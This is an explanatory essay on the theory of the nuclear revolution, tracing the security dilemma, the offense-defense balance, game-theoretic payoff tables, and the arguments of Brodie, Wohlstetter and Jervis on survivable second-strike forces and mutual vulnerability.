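# The Theory of the Nuclear Revolution: Mutual Vulnerability and the Security Dilemma

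## What is the security dilemma, and what makes it milder or worse?

The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that when two great powers can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can win a war against the other, and most of their old reasons for fighting, racing to arm and competing over territory go away. The argument began with Bernard Brodie, an American strategist who wrote soon after Hiroshima, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its fullest form near the end of the Cold War. Critics answer that nuclear-armed states kept competing anyway, and that better sensors, more accurate missiles, missile defenses and perhaps advanced AI could remove the ability to destroy an attacker after being hit, on which the theory depends. Both sides start from the security dilemma, a problem much older than nuclear weapons.

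The security dilemma begins with anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws, so each state has to see to its own safety. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to this lack of a higher authority. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the definition now in common use, which is that many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe, but states have few measures as harmless as that.

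Jervis's best example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain depended on trade and needed a navy large enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But any navy that could do this could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became the stronger one, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British troops any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but he thought the British tended to overlook that their own navy already held Germany's colonies and trade hostage, whether or not anyone in London meant it to.

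### Two games

Jervis used two examples from game theory to show how states that want peace can still end up arming against each other. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of the examples, the Stag Hunt, comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit. Jervis used staying at one's post (cooperating) to represent disarming, and chasing the rabbit (defecting) to represent arming. In the table, the first number is A's ranking of the outcome and the second is B's, with 1 the best and 4 the worst.

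| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both players most want to cooperate with each other. But cooperating gives A its best result if B cooperates and its worst if B does not, so A's decision depends on what it expects B to do, and B faces the same problem. B might misunderstand the situation, impulsively chase a rabbit, or suspect that A is about to chase one. Voicing any of these doubts makes matters worse, because it gives the other player a new reason to defect.

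In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Here A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 1 rather than 2 if B cooperates, and 3 rather than 4 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two rational players who meet once end up at 3, 3, although both would prefer 2, 2. If they expect to keep playing indefinitely, the value of future cooperation gives each a reason not to defect. Jervis treated this repeated version much like the Stag Hunt, with each side willing to give up the power to defect if it could be sure that the other had done so too.

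Officials sometimes reason this way in writing. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer weighed what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### Fear and greed

A state might defect because it hopes to exploit the other side or because it is afraid of being exploited. Jervis thought the fear was the stronger driver of the security dilemma. He made the case in words, but the Stag Hunt allows a short calculation that shows what he had in mind. Write CC for the value to a state of mutual cooperation, DC for defecting while the other cooperates, DD for mutual defection and CD for cooperating while the other defects. If the state thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is the better bet when

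p > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

If CC is worth 10, DC 8, DD 6 and CD 0, to use invented values, a state must be more than 75% confident that the other side will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Raising CD, the payoff for being exploited, to 4 lowers that threshold to 50%. If being exploited is no worse than mutual defection, the threshold falls to zero and the problem disappears. If CD stays at 0 but DC falls to 6, so that exploiting the other side is no better than mutual defection, the threshold is still 60%. Greed therefore makes cooperation harder, but in this game fear of being exploited can prevent cooperation even without greed.

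This is why Jervis emphasized how easy a state is to destroy. He quoted Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England, that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that can survive being cheated or attacked by surprise can wait to see what its rival does before it chooses. In the meantime it can keep fewer arms, which alarms others less. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could watch most disturbances on the Continent calmly and rarely had to threaten others to protect itself. Austria had strong powers on every side and feared that foreign revolutions would spread to its own subjects. It could protect itself only by threatening others, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of his neighbors.

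It does not help much if only one state is hard to hurt, since that state can safely bully the rest. According to Jervis, the best combination is one in which each state could survive being cheated but would suffer badly if cooperation broke down altogether. He thought two situations came close to this, one in which defending is easier than attacking and one in which two states deter each other because neither can protect itself.

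Not every hostile state is afraid. In *Fear Factor*, Charles Glaser (2024) separates greedy states, which the usual advice is to deter, from insecure ones, whose hostility comes from a fear that a military buildup may worsen. Governments have mistaken each kind for the other. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty had a guilty conscience, which did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union was afraid. In the 1930s the British were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis judged that this policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe."

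### The two variables

Anarchy is constant, yet the dilemma is severe in some periods and barely noticeable in others. Jervis explained the difference with two variables.

The offense-defense balance describes whether the technology and geography of the time make it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. Oceans, mountains and fortifications help the defender. So did Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

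The offense-defense balance affects arms races through the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. Suppose 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of offense. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million, and the first state, if it feels it must respond, needs only $25 million. Each round is half the size of the last, so total spending stays below $200 million. If cancelling a dollar takes $1.50 instead, the rounds are $100 million, $150 million and $225 million, and they keep growing.

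The balance also affects whether states with existing forces strike first or wait in a crisis. The summer of 1914 offers an unusually clear comparison. On land, both sides believed that moving first could disrupt the other's mobilization and win a decisive lead, so their armies rushed to attack. In the same weeks, the same governments let their navies wait, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made a sudden attack on a fleet in harbor hopeless. This is only one case, but it also shows that beliefs can matter more than facts. The generals were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Armies that had understood this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking.

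Offense-defense differentiation is whether observers can distinguish forces that protect a state from forces that threaten others. When they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying defensive forces, an aggressor gives warning when it starts buying offensive ones, and governments know which forces to ban. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came close to such a ban. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that neither could easily attack the other across the ocean. Jervis admitted that such treaties have been rare.

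Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even a state that wants only safety has to arm, and perhaps attack, like an aggressor. | A milder dilemma: a state's arms protect it more than they threaten its neighbors. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can still pay, so states must watch each other closely. | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone, and aggressors give themselves away. |

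Jervis put most of history in the top right cell, since attacking is usually harder than defending but armies that can hold ground can usually also take it. European states before 1914 behaved much as if they were in the top left cell. He argued that if their leaders had understood their weapons, they would have been in the bottom right.

### Can anyone tell a shield from a sword?

The oldest objection to this scheme is that most weapons serve both offense and defense. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a proper French armored reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing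 troops, even though such missiles look purely defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range.

Jervis accepted all of these cases but replied that many weapons are still clearly offensive or defensive. Defense means keeping the enemy out, so anything that can do that but cannot advance is defensive, such as fortresses, fixed guns and warning systems. For harder cases, he proposed asking which side would still need the weapon if the other had none. France could have done without tanks in 1940 if Germany had had none, but Germany needed them whatever France did, because only tanks offered a chance of breaking the French lines. This test seems to me a real answer to Madariaga, though Jervis himself gave up on classifying most warships and tactical aircraft.

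Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists the further complaints that states misjudge the balance, that other factors matter more, and that no one has defined or measured the balance in a way that others accept. Some scholars tested the theory against battle outcomes and the frequency of wars and reported that it failed. Lynn-Jones found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he too advised working with several balances instead of looking for a single one. More recently, Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, challenged the direction of the effect, arguing that states fare worst when the offense has a moderate advantage, because they must then spend heavily to deter attack and the wars that do occur are long and destructive. Where the offense is very strong, wars are more likely but tend to be smaller and quicker.

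For conventional war, then, the four worlds are more useful for sorting cases than for making predictions. The narrower question in nuclear strategy is whether an attacker could destroy enough of the other side's weapons to escape retaliation.

### The nuclear vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh any gain. A first strike is a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not yet used nuclear weapons. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has absorbed a first strike. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces, while countervalue attacks target its cities and economy.

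Whether a state can retaliate depends a good deal on where it keeps its weapons, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the main choices:

- Silos, which are hardened underground launchers, protect accurate, fast-reacting missiles against almost anything short of a direct hit, but they cannot move out of the way of an accurate warhead.
- Mobile launchers carry missiles on trucks or railcars and survive by being hard to find.
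- Submarines are the hardest of all to find and destroy, at the price of difficult communications and, traditionally, somewhat less accurate missiles.
- Bombers can turn back after takeoff and fly again, but they are slow, and an enemy can destroy them on the ground or in the air.

The United States spread its weapons across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and its traditional doctrine required each of the three to be able to destroy the Soviet Union alone.

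## Why did Brodie and Wohlstetter make surviving a first attack the basis of security?

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped studying sea power within days and began working on a strategy for the new weapon. He published his conclusions in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a collection he edited and wrote with Wolfers and colleagues. In the first chapter he set out eight postulates about the bomb, and in the second he worked out what armed forces could still usefully do if the postulates were true.

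### Brodie's argument

The first postulate was that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, estimated that the one dropped on Nagasaki could have leveled ten square miles if the city's built-up area had been that large. New York covered 365 square miles, but Brodie thought ten such bombs in the right places would end its contribution to the economy. Some Air Forces officers played down the weapon by saying that 500 or more bombers with ordinary bombs could have wrecked Hiroshima in two days of routine raids. Brodie agreed, but added that the same bombers carrying atomic bombs could wreck 500 cities like it in that time.

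No defense could stop enough of the bombs either. On London's best day against the German V-1 flying bomb, August 28, 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. Four reached London, and a large city could easily absorb that many V-1s, but not four atomic bombs. A defense against atomic attack would have to be perfect, and Brodie found no defense in military history that had come close. Distance offered little protection. An ordinary raid was worthwhile only if most of the planes came home and carried a heavy load, which cut a bomber's useful range to less than a quarter of the distance it could fly. A single atomic bomb justified a one-way trip, so the great powers could now destroy each other's cities from their own territory.

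Superior numbers also mattered much less. Suppose a country has 5,000 bombs and needs 500 hits to eliminate its enemy's industry. It can miss nine times for every hit and still succeed, so even a much better air force would not save the enemy's cities. Brodie also argued that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either side's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other has 2,000. A larger army could protect its country by defeating a smaller one, but a larger stockpile of bombs gives no such protection.

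Many of the scientists who had built the bomb concluded from facts like these that it favored the attacker. Oppenheimer called atomic bombs weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror." Brodie (1946) replied in his chapter *Implications for Military Policy* that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. Otherwise, destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own would do it little good. Even if it were certain to win, it would suffer more destruction than Germany had in defeat. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, or even just the attacker's belief that there was a good chance.

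Brodie famously concluded from this that although the military's main purpose had until then been to win wars, "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Brodie wrote that if a state could use the bomb without suffering substantial retaliation, the bomb would encourage aggression. The first step in American security was therefore to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack. He did not believe that the horror of the bomb would keep the peace. People had dreaded war more in the 1930s than in perhaps any earlier period, but war came anyway because a few dictators and their generals thought they could attack with little loss to themselves.

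He then looked for every situation in which an attacker might escape retaliation. One was a nuclear monopoly, which could return if states agreed to ban the bomb and one secretly cheated. Others were a large lead in rockets or aircraft, and a government so concentrated in one city that a single bomb could throw the resistance into confusion. He thought the worst danger was a military leadership that kept planning for the last war. American commanders still assumed they could expand a small peacetime force after fighting began, although the factories they were counting on would be gone.

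Brodie proposed a retaliatory force isolated from the rest of the country. It would occupy many widely scattered reservations, with its own communications and with its bombs and their carriers underground where possible. Its commander would have the authority to strike back without orders once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since his superiors might be dead by then. Brodie kept this force separate from the troops who would invade the enemy and from those who would resist invasion and help the stricken areas, so that nobody could divert it to relief work.

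This idea later became known as the secure second strike. Brodie also wrote that preserving the power to strike back might prove largely the same as reducing a country's vulnerability. It was Jervis, not Brodie, who argued three decades later that nuclear weapons therefore give the defense the advantage.

Brodie's argument had two weaknesses. The first, which worried Brodie himself, was that the bomb might help a blackmailer. Hitler had made several conquests without fighting because his opponents dreaded war more openly than he did, and a future aggressor might use atomic weapons in the same way until the other side felt it had to fight. The second was Brodie's view that an attacker was unlikely to be able to count on destroying all of its victim's means of retaliation in a first strike. That was a reasonable guess in 1946, but it assumed that bombs would be too scarce to use on targets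 smaller or more scattered than cities. Once states had thousands of bombs, an airfield full of bombers became a sensible target.

### Viner and Borden

Jacob Viner, an economist who had supervised Brodie's doctorate, made a parallel argument in *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (1946, reprinted in 2024). He also held that cities were highly vulnerable and very hard to defend. But he doubted the view, widely held at the time, that the side that struck first would gain a great advantage. According to Stanford slides on the paper, he reasoned that states would not keep their atomic weapons in one place. An attacker could then burn its enemy's cities and still lose its own. Viner thought that even a small country might become more than a pawn if it was big enough to make atomic bombs, because its conqueror would suffer losses. He still placed much of his hope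 for peace in careful diplomacy among the great powers and support for the United Nations.

William Borden expected a different kind of atomic war. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), the main thesis of his book *There Will Be No Time* was that cities and industries no longer mattered in wartime, so victory would depend on eliminating the enemy's forces and stockpiles. Borden wanted the United States to disperse its stockpiles among carriers, submarines and naval bases, and to build a large espionage service to guard against surprise.

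Borden's conclusion follows from one of Brodie's own premises. Brodie had insisted that a country under atomic attack would have to fight with the weapons it already had, because it could produce nothing useful afterward. If factories cannot affect the outcome, an attacker who wants to win has little military reason to bomb them and should bomb the weapons instead. Brodie would have to answer that the attacker will not find all the weapons, and that those left will be used against the attacker's cities. The two men therefore disagreed less about what a rational attacker would target than about whether the attack could succeed. Neither had much evidence, since in 1946 no country had the kind of force they were describing.

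### Wohlstetter's objection

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, which Slantchev estimates were 10 to 100 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Soviet Union had also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could carry a warhead to America. Most commentators thought the result was a stalemate. Winston Churchill, George Kennan and the leaders of both American parties held some version of the view that neither of two nuclear powers could destroy the other without being destroyed itself.

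Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the Air Force, thought their reasoning was incomplete. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that having nuclear weapons is different from still having them after an attack. The United States had reacted to Sputnik by ordering more bombers and missiles to match the Soviet Union. But one outdated atomic bomb dropped by an obsolete plane could destroy a whole field of the newest jets. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote, and he called this a capability to "strike second."

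Wohlstetter's favorite target was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. In Rovere's favor, Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater. He still put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. Any bombers already in the air would have to get past an alerted air defense.

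The calculation is an effective reply, but its numbers are hypothetical. In 1958 the Soviet Union had nothing like 10,000 missiles, and the United States had far more than ten bombers. The calculation shows that basing and relative numbers can decide whether any retaliation takes place, but not that the actual balance was as delicate as the title suggested. For that claim, Wohlstetter relied on forecasts about the 1960s that he described as wildly uncertain.

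He had a better answer to the claim that uncertainty alone would deter an attacker, which was that the two sides are not equally uncertain. The attacker knows how many missiles it has and how accurate they are, and it can watch the defender for years before choosing when to strike. A defender who does not know these things should not assume that the attacker is just as uncertain.

Wohlstetter also disagreed with Brodie about how much fear is enough to deter an attack. Brodie had thought that a good chance of retaliation would stop any reasonable government. Wohlstetter argued that a government would weigh the risk of striking against the risk of not striking. Soviet leaders might see not striking as dangerous if they were about to lose a war on their borders, faced a revolt that could spread from their satellites to Russia itself, or expected an American attack. Russia had lost more than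 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders believed that a surprise attack would keep their losses below that, striking first could look safer. The fear of an American attack is another case of the security dilemma, because a vulnerable force gives both its owner and its enemy a reason to strike first.

### Six obstacles between peace and retaliation

A force can deter only if it overcomes six obstacles in turn. Wohlstetter assessed the main weapons of the day against each one.

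| Obstacle | Which weapons had trouble in Wohlstetter's judgment |
|---|---|
| **Operating in peacetime**, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms | Missiles on European roads, bombers constantly in the air, and bombs in orbit |
| **Surviving the attack** | Bombers on the ground, especially against missiles fired from the sea |
| **Deciding to retaliate and sending the order** | Submarines, airborne bombers and other mobile launchers, because an enemy can jam their radio links or destroy the centers that control them |
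| **Reaching enemy territory with enough fuel** | Most American bombers, which needed tankers or foreign bases |
| **Getting past fighters and defensive missiles** | Small missiles, which have little room for decoys |
| **Destroying the target** despite shelters and evacuation | Small, inaccurate missiles |

Measures that help at one obstacle often hurt at another. Keeping more bombers in the air protects them from attack, but it also raises the risk of an accident and costs so much that the country can afford fewer planes, which leaves fewer to get past the defenses. Official figures from 1956 gave an average of 31 hours of flying per plane per month, about 4% of the time, and that included planes without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the American bomber force was airborne and ready at all times.

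The final obstacle shows how far Wohlstetter had moved from Brodie's first postulate. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons, landing with an average error of two miles, would kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. With strong blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60 weapons to do the same, and with shelters deep in rock it might need more than a thousand. The last two figures assume that the shelters exist and that people reach them in time. According to Slantchev, American civil defense was never very good. The fallout shelters had room for everyone, but many lacked basics such as water.

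### The bomber bases

Much of this thinking came out of earlier work at RAND on the more practical question of where the Air Force should keep its bombers. At the end of the 1940s, bases near the Soviet Union seemed an obvious way to save money. A bomber's weight and cost rise at an increasing rate with the distance it must fly without refueling, and so does the cost of extending its range with tankers. With nearby bases, the same budget would put many more planes over their targets, and they could return for another load.

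Relying on those bases became riskier once the Soviet Union could strike them. Wohlstetter estimated in 1958 that Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as they could at intercontinental range, with missiles more than twice as accurate. The short distance also left very little room to detect an attack. A plan that could send the most bombers over Russia from undamaged bases could leave almost none after a surprise attack.

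Spreading the planes among more bases helped only up to a point. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. A missile that cost about $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter found that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so in terms of Jervis's cost-exchange ratio, the defender would run out of money first.

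The Air Force's solution, adopted in the early 1950s, was to bring many of the bombers home and use the foreign bases mainly for refueling, especially on the way back from a strike. A surprise attack on the bases would then disrupt the return trip but leave retaliation possible. Wohlstetter strongly criticized the plan to put Thor and Jupiter, two intermediate-range missiles, in allied countries because they would sit permanently within reach of Soviet forces, as the bombers once had. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so a government would wait for much clearer evidence before firing one. If two governments had to agree, they would wait even longer.

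### Silos and submarines

Wohlstetter already knew of the two weapons that would do most to meet his objection. Minuteman was a solid-fueled missile that could stand ready in a dispersed, hardened silo, and Polaris was a missile that a submarine could fire while submerged. He expected both to do well against a surprise attack but complained that their admirers presented them as a guaranteed solution. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960, and the first Minutemen went on alert in 1962.

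Silos made a first strike less favorable to the attacker. Slantchev gives a rule of thumb that an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo and only one to destroy a city. As long as each missile carried a single warhead, an attacker had to use two missiles to destroy one in a silo, whereas one missile could destroy a squadron of bombers. Missiles with several warheads later changed this ratio. Submarines relied on concealment instead. A government with either kind of force also had less need to fire on an uncertain warning, since it could wait to see whether the attack was real.

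Submarines still had trouble with the third obstacle, receiving the order to fire. In 1946 Brodie had addressed the same problem by proposing that the commander of the retaliatory force be allowed to act alone. This would make retaliation more certain, but it would also risk a war that no political leader had chosen.

### How Brodie changed his mind

Brodie also moved to RAND, and in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) he accepted much of what Wohlstetter and his colleagues had found there. He now focused on protecting the retaliatory force from surprise attack, which he treated as a difficult and expensive task that a government could get wrong. He also qualified his famous sentence about averting wars. Deterrence might fail, he argued, and although almost any nuclear war would be terrible, some would be much worse than others, so the armed forces had to consider how a war would go as well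 as how to prevent it. This made room for Borden's way of thinking, which Brodie had mostly excluded in 1946.

Brodie's later *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966) moved further from his early views. In 1946 he had written that no country would be stupid enough to invite retaliation by using only a few atomic bombs. Now he argued that NATO's readiness to use a few could deter a Soviet attack, and that using them need not lead to an all-out exchange. American officials by then wanted NATO to rely more on conventional forces in Europe, partly because they feared that any use of nuclear weapons would escalate that far. Brodie had once favored fighting with conventional forces first, but he now thought this fear was exaggerated.

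## Why did Jervis say that mutual vulnerability works like an advantage for the defense?

By the 1970s most strategists believed that both superpowers had the kind of force Wohlstetter had called for, one that could strike back after a surprise attack. Neither could protect its cities. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction (MAD). In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked how MAD affected his two variables, the offense-defense balance and the ease of telling offensive forces from defensive ones.

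Jervis called the impossibility of defense against nuclear weapons "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence," even though weapons that nothing can stop seem at first to be the most offensive ever built. He concluded that the effect on the security dilemma was "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense."

Jervis's conclusion depends on a distinction that Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, explained in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). A state can dissuade an attacker by building defenses so strong that the attacker expects to fail, or it can remain defenseless and threaten a punishment that outweighs anything the attacker might gain. In *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité* (1989), Jervis traced the idea of punishment back to the Spartan raids on the fields of Athens, but he thought it had been only one consideration among many until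 nuclear weapons made it the main one.

### The four reasons

Jervis gave four reasons for treating mutual vulnerability as if the defense had the advantage.

**Security is cheap.** The United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. Most of that paid for redundant systems, as insurance against the worst cases imaginable.

**Both sides can have secure retaliatory forces at the same time.** An American missile that can survive a Soviet attack does not stop Soviet missiles from surviving an American one, whereas the fleet that made Britain safe before 1914 made Germany less safe. In his 1989 article, Jervis added that a state that wants peace may even feel safer when its enemy's forces are safe. The economist Thomas Schelling had described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack," in which each side might strike only because it expects the other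 to. An enemy confident that it can retaliate after a surprise attack has less reason to fear one.

**Mutual vulnerability survives large changes in the other side's forces.** A state needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate, so it does not have to match every increase on the other side. Jervis argued that a state could cancel its rival's spending on a first strike by spending much less on protecting its own weapons. Wohlstetter had estimated the opposite for the bomber bases, where the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Silos and submarines make a cost advantage for the defender plausible, but Jervis gave no figures for it, and the whole argument depends on it.

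**Nobody gains by striking first in a crisis.** If the victim can retaliate after any attack, a frightened government can safely wait, as the navies did in 1914, unlike the armies.

Deterrence differs in an important way from a real defense such as a fortress, which still protects the people inside it after the enemy attacks. As Waltz pointed out, purely deterrent forces provide no defense, so they cannot limit the damage of a war they fail to prevent.

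### A payoff example

An example with invented numbers shows how survivable forces change the incentive to arm. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep their nuclear forces as they are or build weapons that might destroy the other's forces. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| Neither force can survive an attack | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
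| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both states build and end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Now suppose that both forces can survive anything the other side might build. Building still costs 1, but it buys nothing.

| Both forces can survive an attack | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by holding, whatever B does. A therefore does not need to trust B, whereas cooperation in the Stag Hunt required each hunter to trust the others. The two states can remain as hostile as before and still have no reason for an arms race.

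The result depends on the assumption that a state gains nothing by building more weapons. If building them brings a bargaining advantage or a chance of a technical breakthrough worth more than the cost, both states will build again. Most later objections to the theory challenge this assumption.

### Which weapons become threatening?

Mutual vulnerability also changes which weapons count as offensive. Between the world wars, most statesmen classed weapons that threatened civilians as offensive, which Jervis considered reasonable for that period. But when neither side can protect its civilians, a force aimed at cities is useful for little except retaliation. A state that used such a force would lose its own cities in return, so it can credibly threaten to do so only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. It could not plausibly make the same threat to force a rival out of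 a position the rival already held.

If a state could protect its people, whether by shooting down missiles, sheltering the population, or destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, it could threaten others without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore concluded that "offensive weapons are those that provide defense." He thought that seeking such protection would create a severe security dilemma, even if the state wanted it only for its own safety.

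This explains some arms control positions that would otherwise look perverse. Some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile silos, because defending cities weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, while defending silos preserves one's own. Many analysts wanted to limit warhead accuracy, which matters much more for hitting silos than for hitting cities. They also accepted missiles that scattered several warheads over a single target, which helped a retaliatory strike get past city defenses. But they opposed MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each strike a different target, because these made it easier to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground.

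### Missiles on land and at sea

Land-based missiles are hard to classify as offensive or defensive because the same missile can destroy a city in retaliation or a silo in a first strike. A state that wants plenty of insurance and a state that is planning an attack will both buy many of them, so other states can infer little about the owner's intentions from the size of its force. More missiles on one side also increase the threat to the other side's silos.

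Submarines largely remove this problem. Jervis thought their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, though he cited work by the analyst Desmond Ball that suggested otherwise. More importantly, he argued that submarine missiles are not the main threat to other submarine missiles, because the hard part of attacking a submarine is finding it, which takes anti-submarine forces. A state that wants only to retaliate can buy as many missile submarines as it likes without buying the equipment to hunt the other side's. If both sides do this, neither has to respond to the size of the other's force.

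Jervis saw two complications. A state may need to study submarine hunting just to learn whether its own submarines are safe. Also, some submarines do not carry nuclear missiles but use torpedoes to sink ships. American officials planning for a long war in Europe wanted to protect Atlantic shipping from these submarines, and forces built for that purpose might also threaten the Soviet missile submarines. Jervis thought that the United States could design an anti-submarine force that protected shipping without threatening the missile submarines, although it would be difficult. He suggested that it might be worth giving up some protection for shipping to reassure the Soviet Union.

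These differences allowed him to place possible nuclear postures in his four worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense (here, retaliation) has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's weapons, and both know it. | Both sides rely on well-protected land-based missiles with single warheads, or both plan for limited nuclear strikes. |
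| **Observers can tell them apart** | Both sides rely on submarines, but submarine hunting works very well. | Both sides rely on submarines, submarine hunting works badly, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. |

Putting more warheads on each missile can move two states from the top right cell to the top left. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and, following Slantchev's rule of thumb, it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With single warheads, an attacker would use up its entire force to destroy 500 silos, and the victim would have 500 missiles left. With four warheads on each missile, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 silos with 500 missiles and keep the other 500. A real attack would be less tidy, but each side would still have more reason to strike first. Jervis warned that reliance on land-based missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) could recreate the most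 dangerous of the four worlds.

Jervis thought the superpowers had already been close to that world in the 1950s, when both relied on vulnerable bombers. It helped that leaders did not fully understand their position, because if they had, they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

Jervis doubted that peaceful states in the bottom left cell would refrain for long from threatening their rivals' submarines, even though such restraint could make the cell safe. Few governments want to depend entirely on an enemy's fear of retaliation. A government that knows it has no plans to attack is also likely to assume that nobody could feel threatened by its submarine hunting.

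### What the 1989 book added

The 1978 article was about why states arm and when they can cooperate. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis turned to how they would behave toward each other. The theory's critics usually test it against five predictions from that book, which several scholars discussed thirty years later in a symposium introduced by Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*:

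- The superpowers will stay at peace with each other.
- Crises between them will be rare.
- Neither side will be eager to push a bargaining advantage to the limit.
- The existing order will be relatively easy to maintain.
- Political outcomes will not closely follow either the nuclear or the conventional balance of forces.

The prediction of peace follows from the claim that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis treated a country as winning a war if it ended up better off than it would have by conceding. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but fighting made sense because they were still better off than if they had let Hitler have his way. In a nuclear war, both sides would do worse than if they had made whatever concessions were needed to avoid it.

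American officials often used a different standard. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States in "discernably better shape than the Soviet Union" after a nuclear war. Jervis objected that this standard ignores what the war was about and whether the country in better shape would regret having fought it. Under this standard, a country could consider almost any amount of destruction a success as long as its rival ended up worse off.

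The speed of a nuclear war also matters. A conventional war usually has to last a long time to do enormous damage, so a government that finds its losses unbearable can try to negotiate before they get worse. A nuclear war could destroy both countries within days or even hours, so a government has to think about total destruction before the fighting starts. *Robert Jervis* (Krepon, 2012) reproduces a passage from the book in which Jervis argued that leaders hold back because they dread having to fight such a war at all, whether or not they would lose it.

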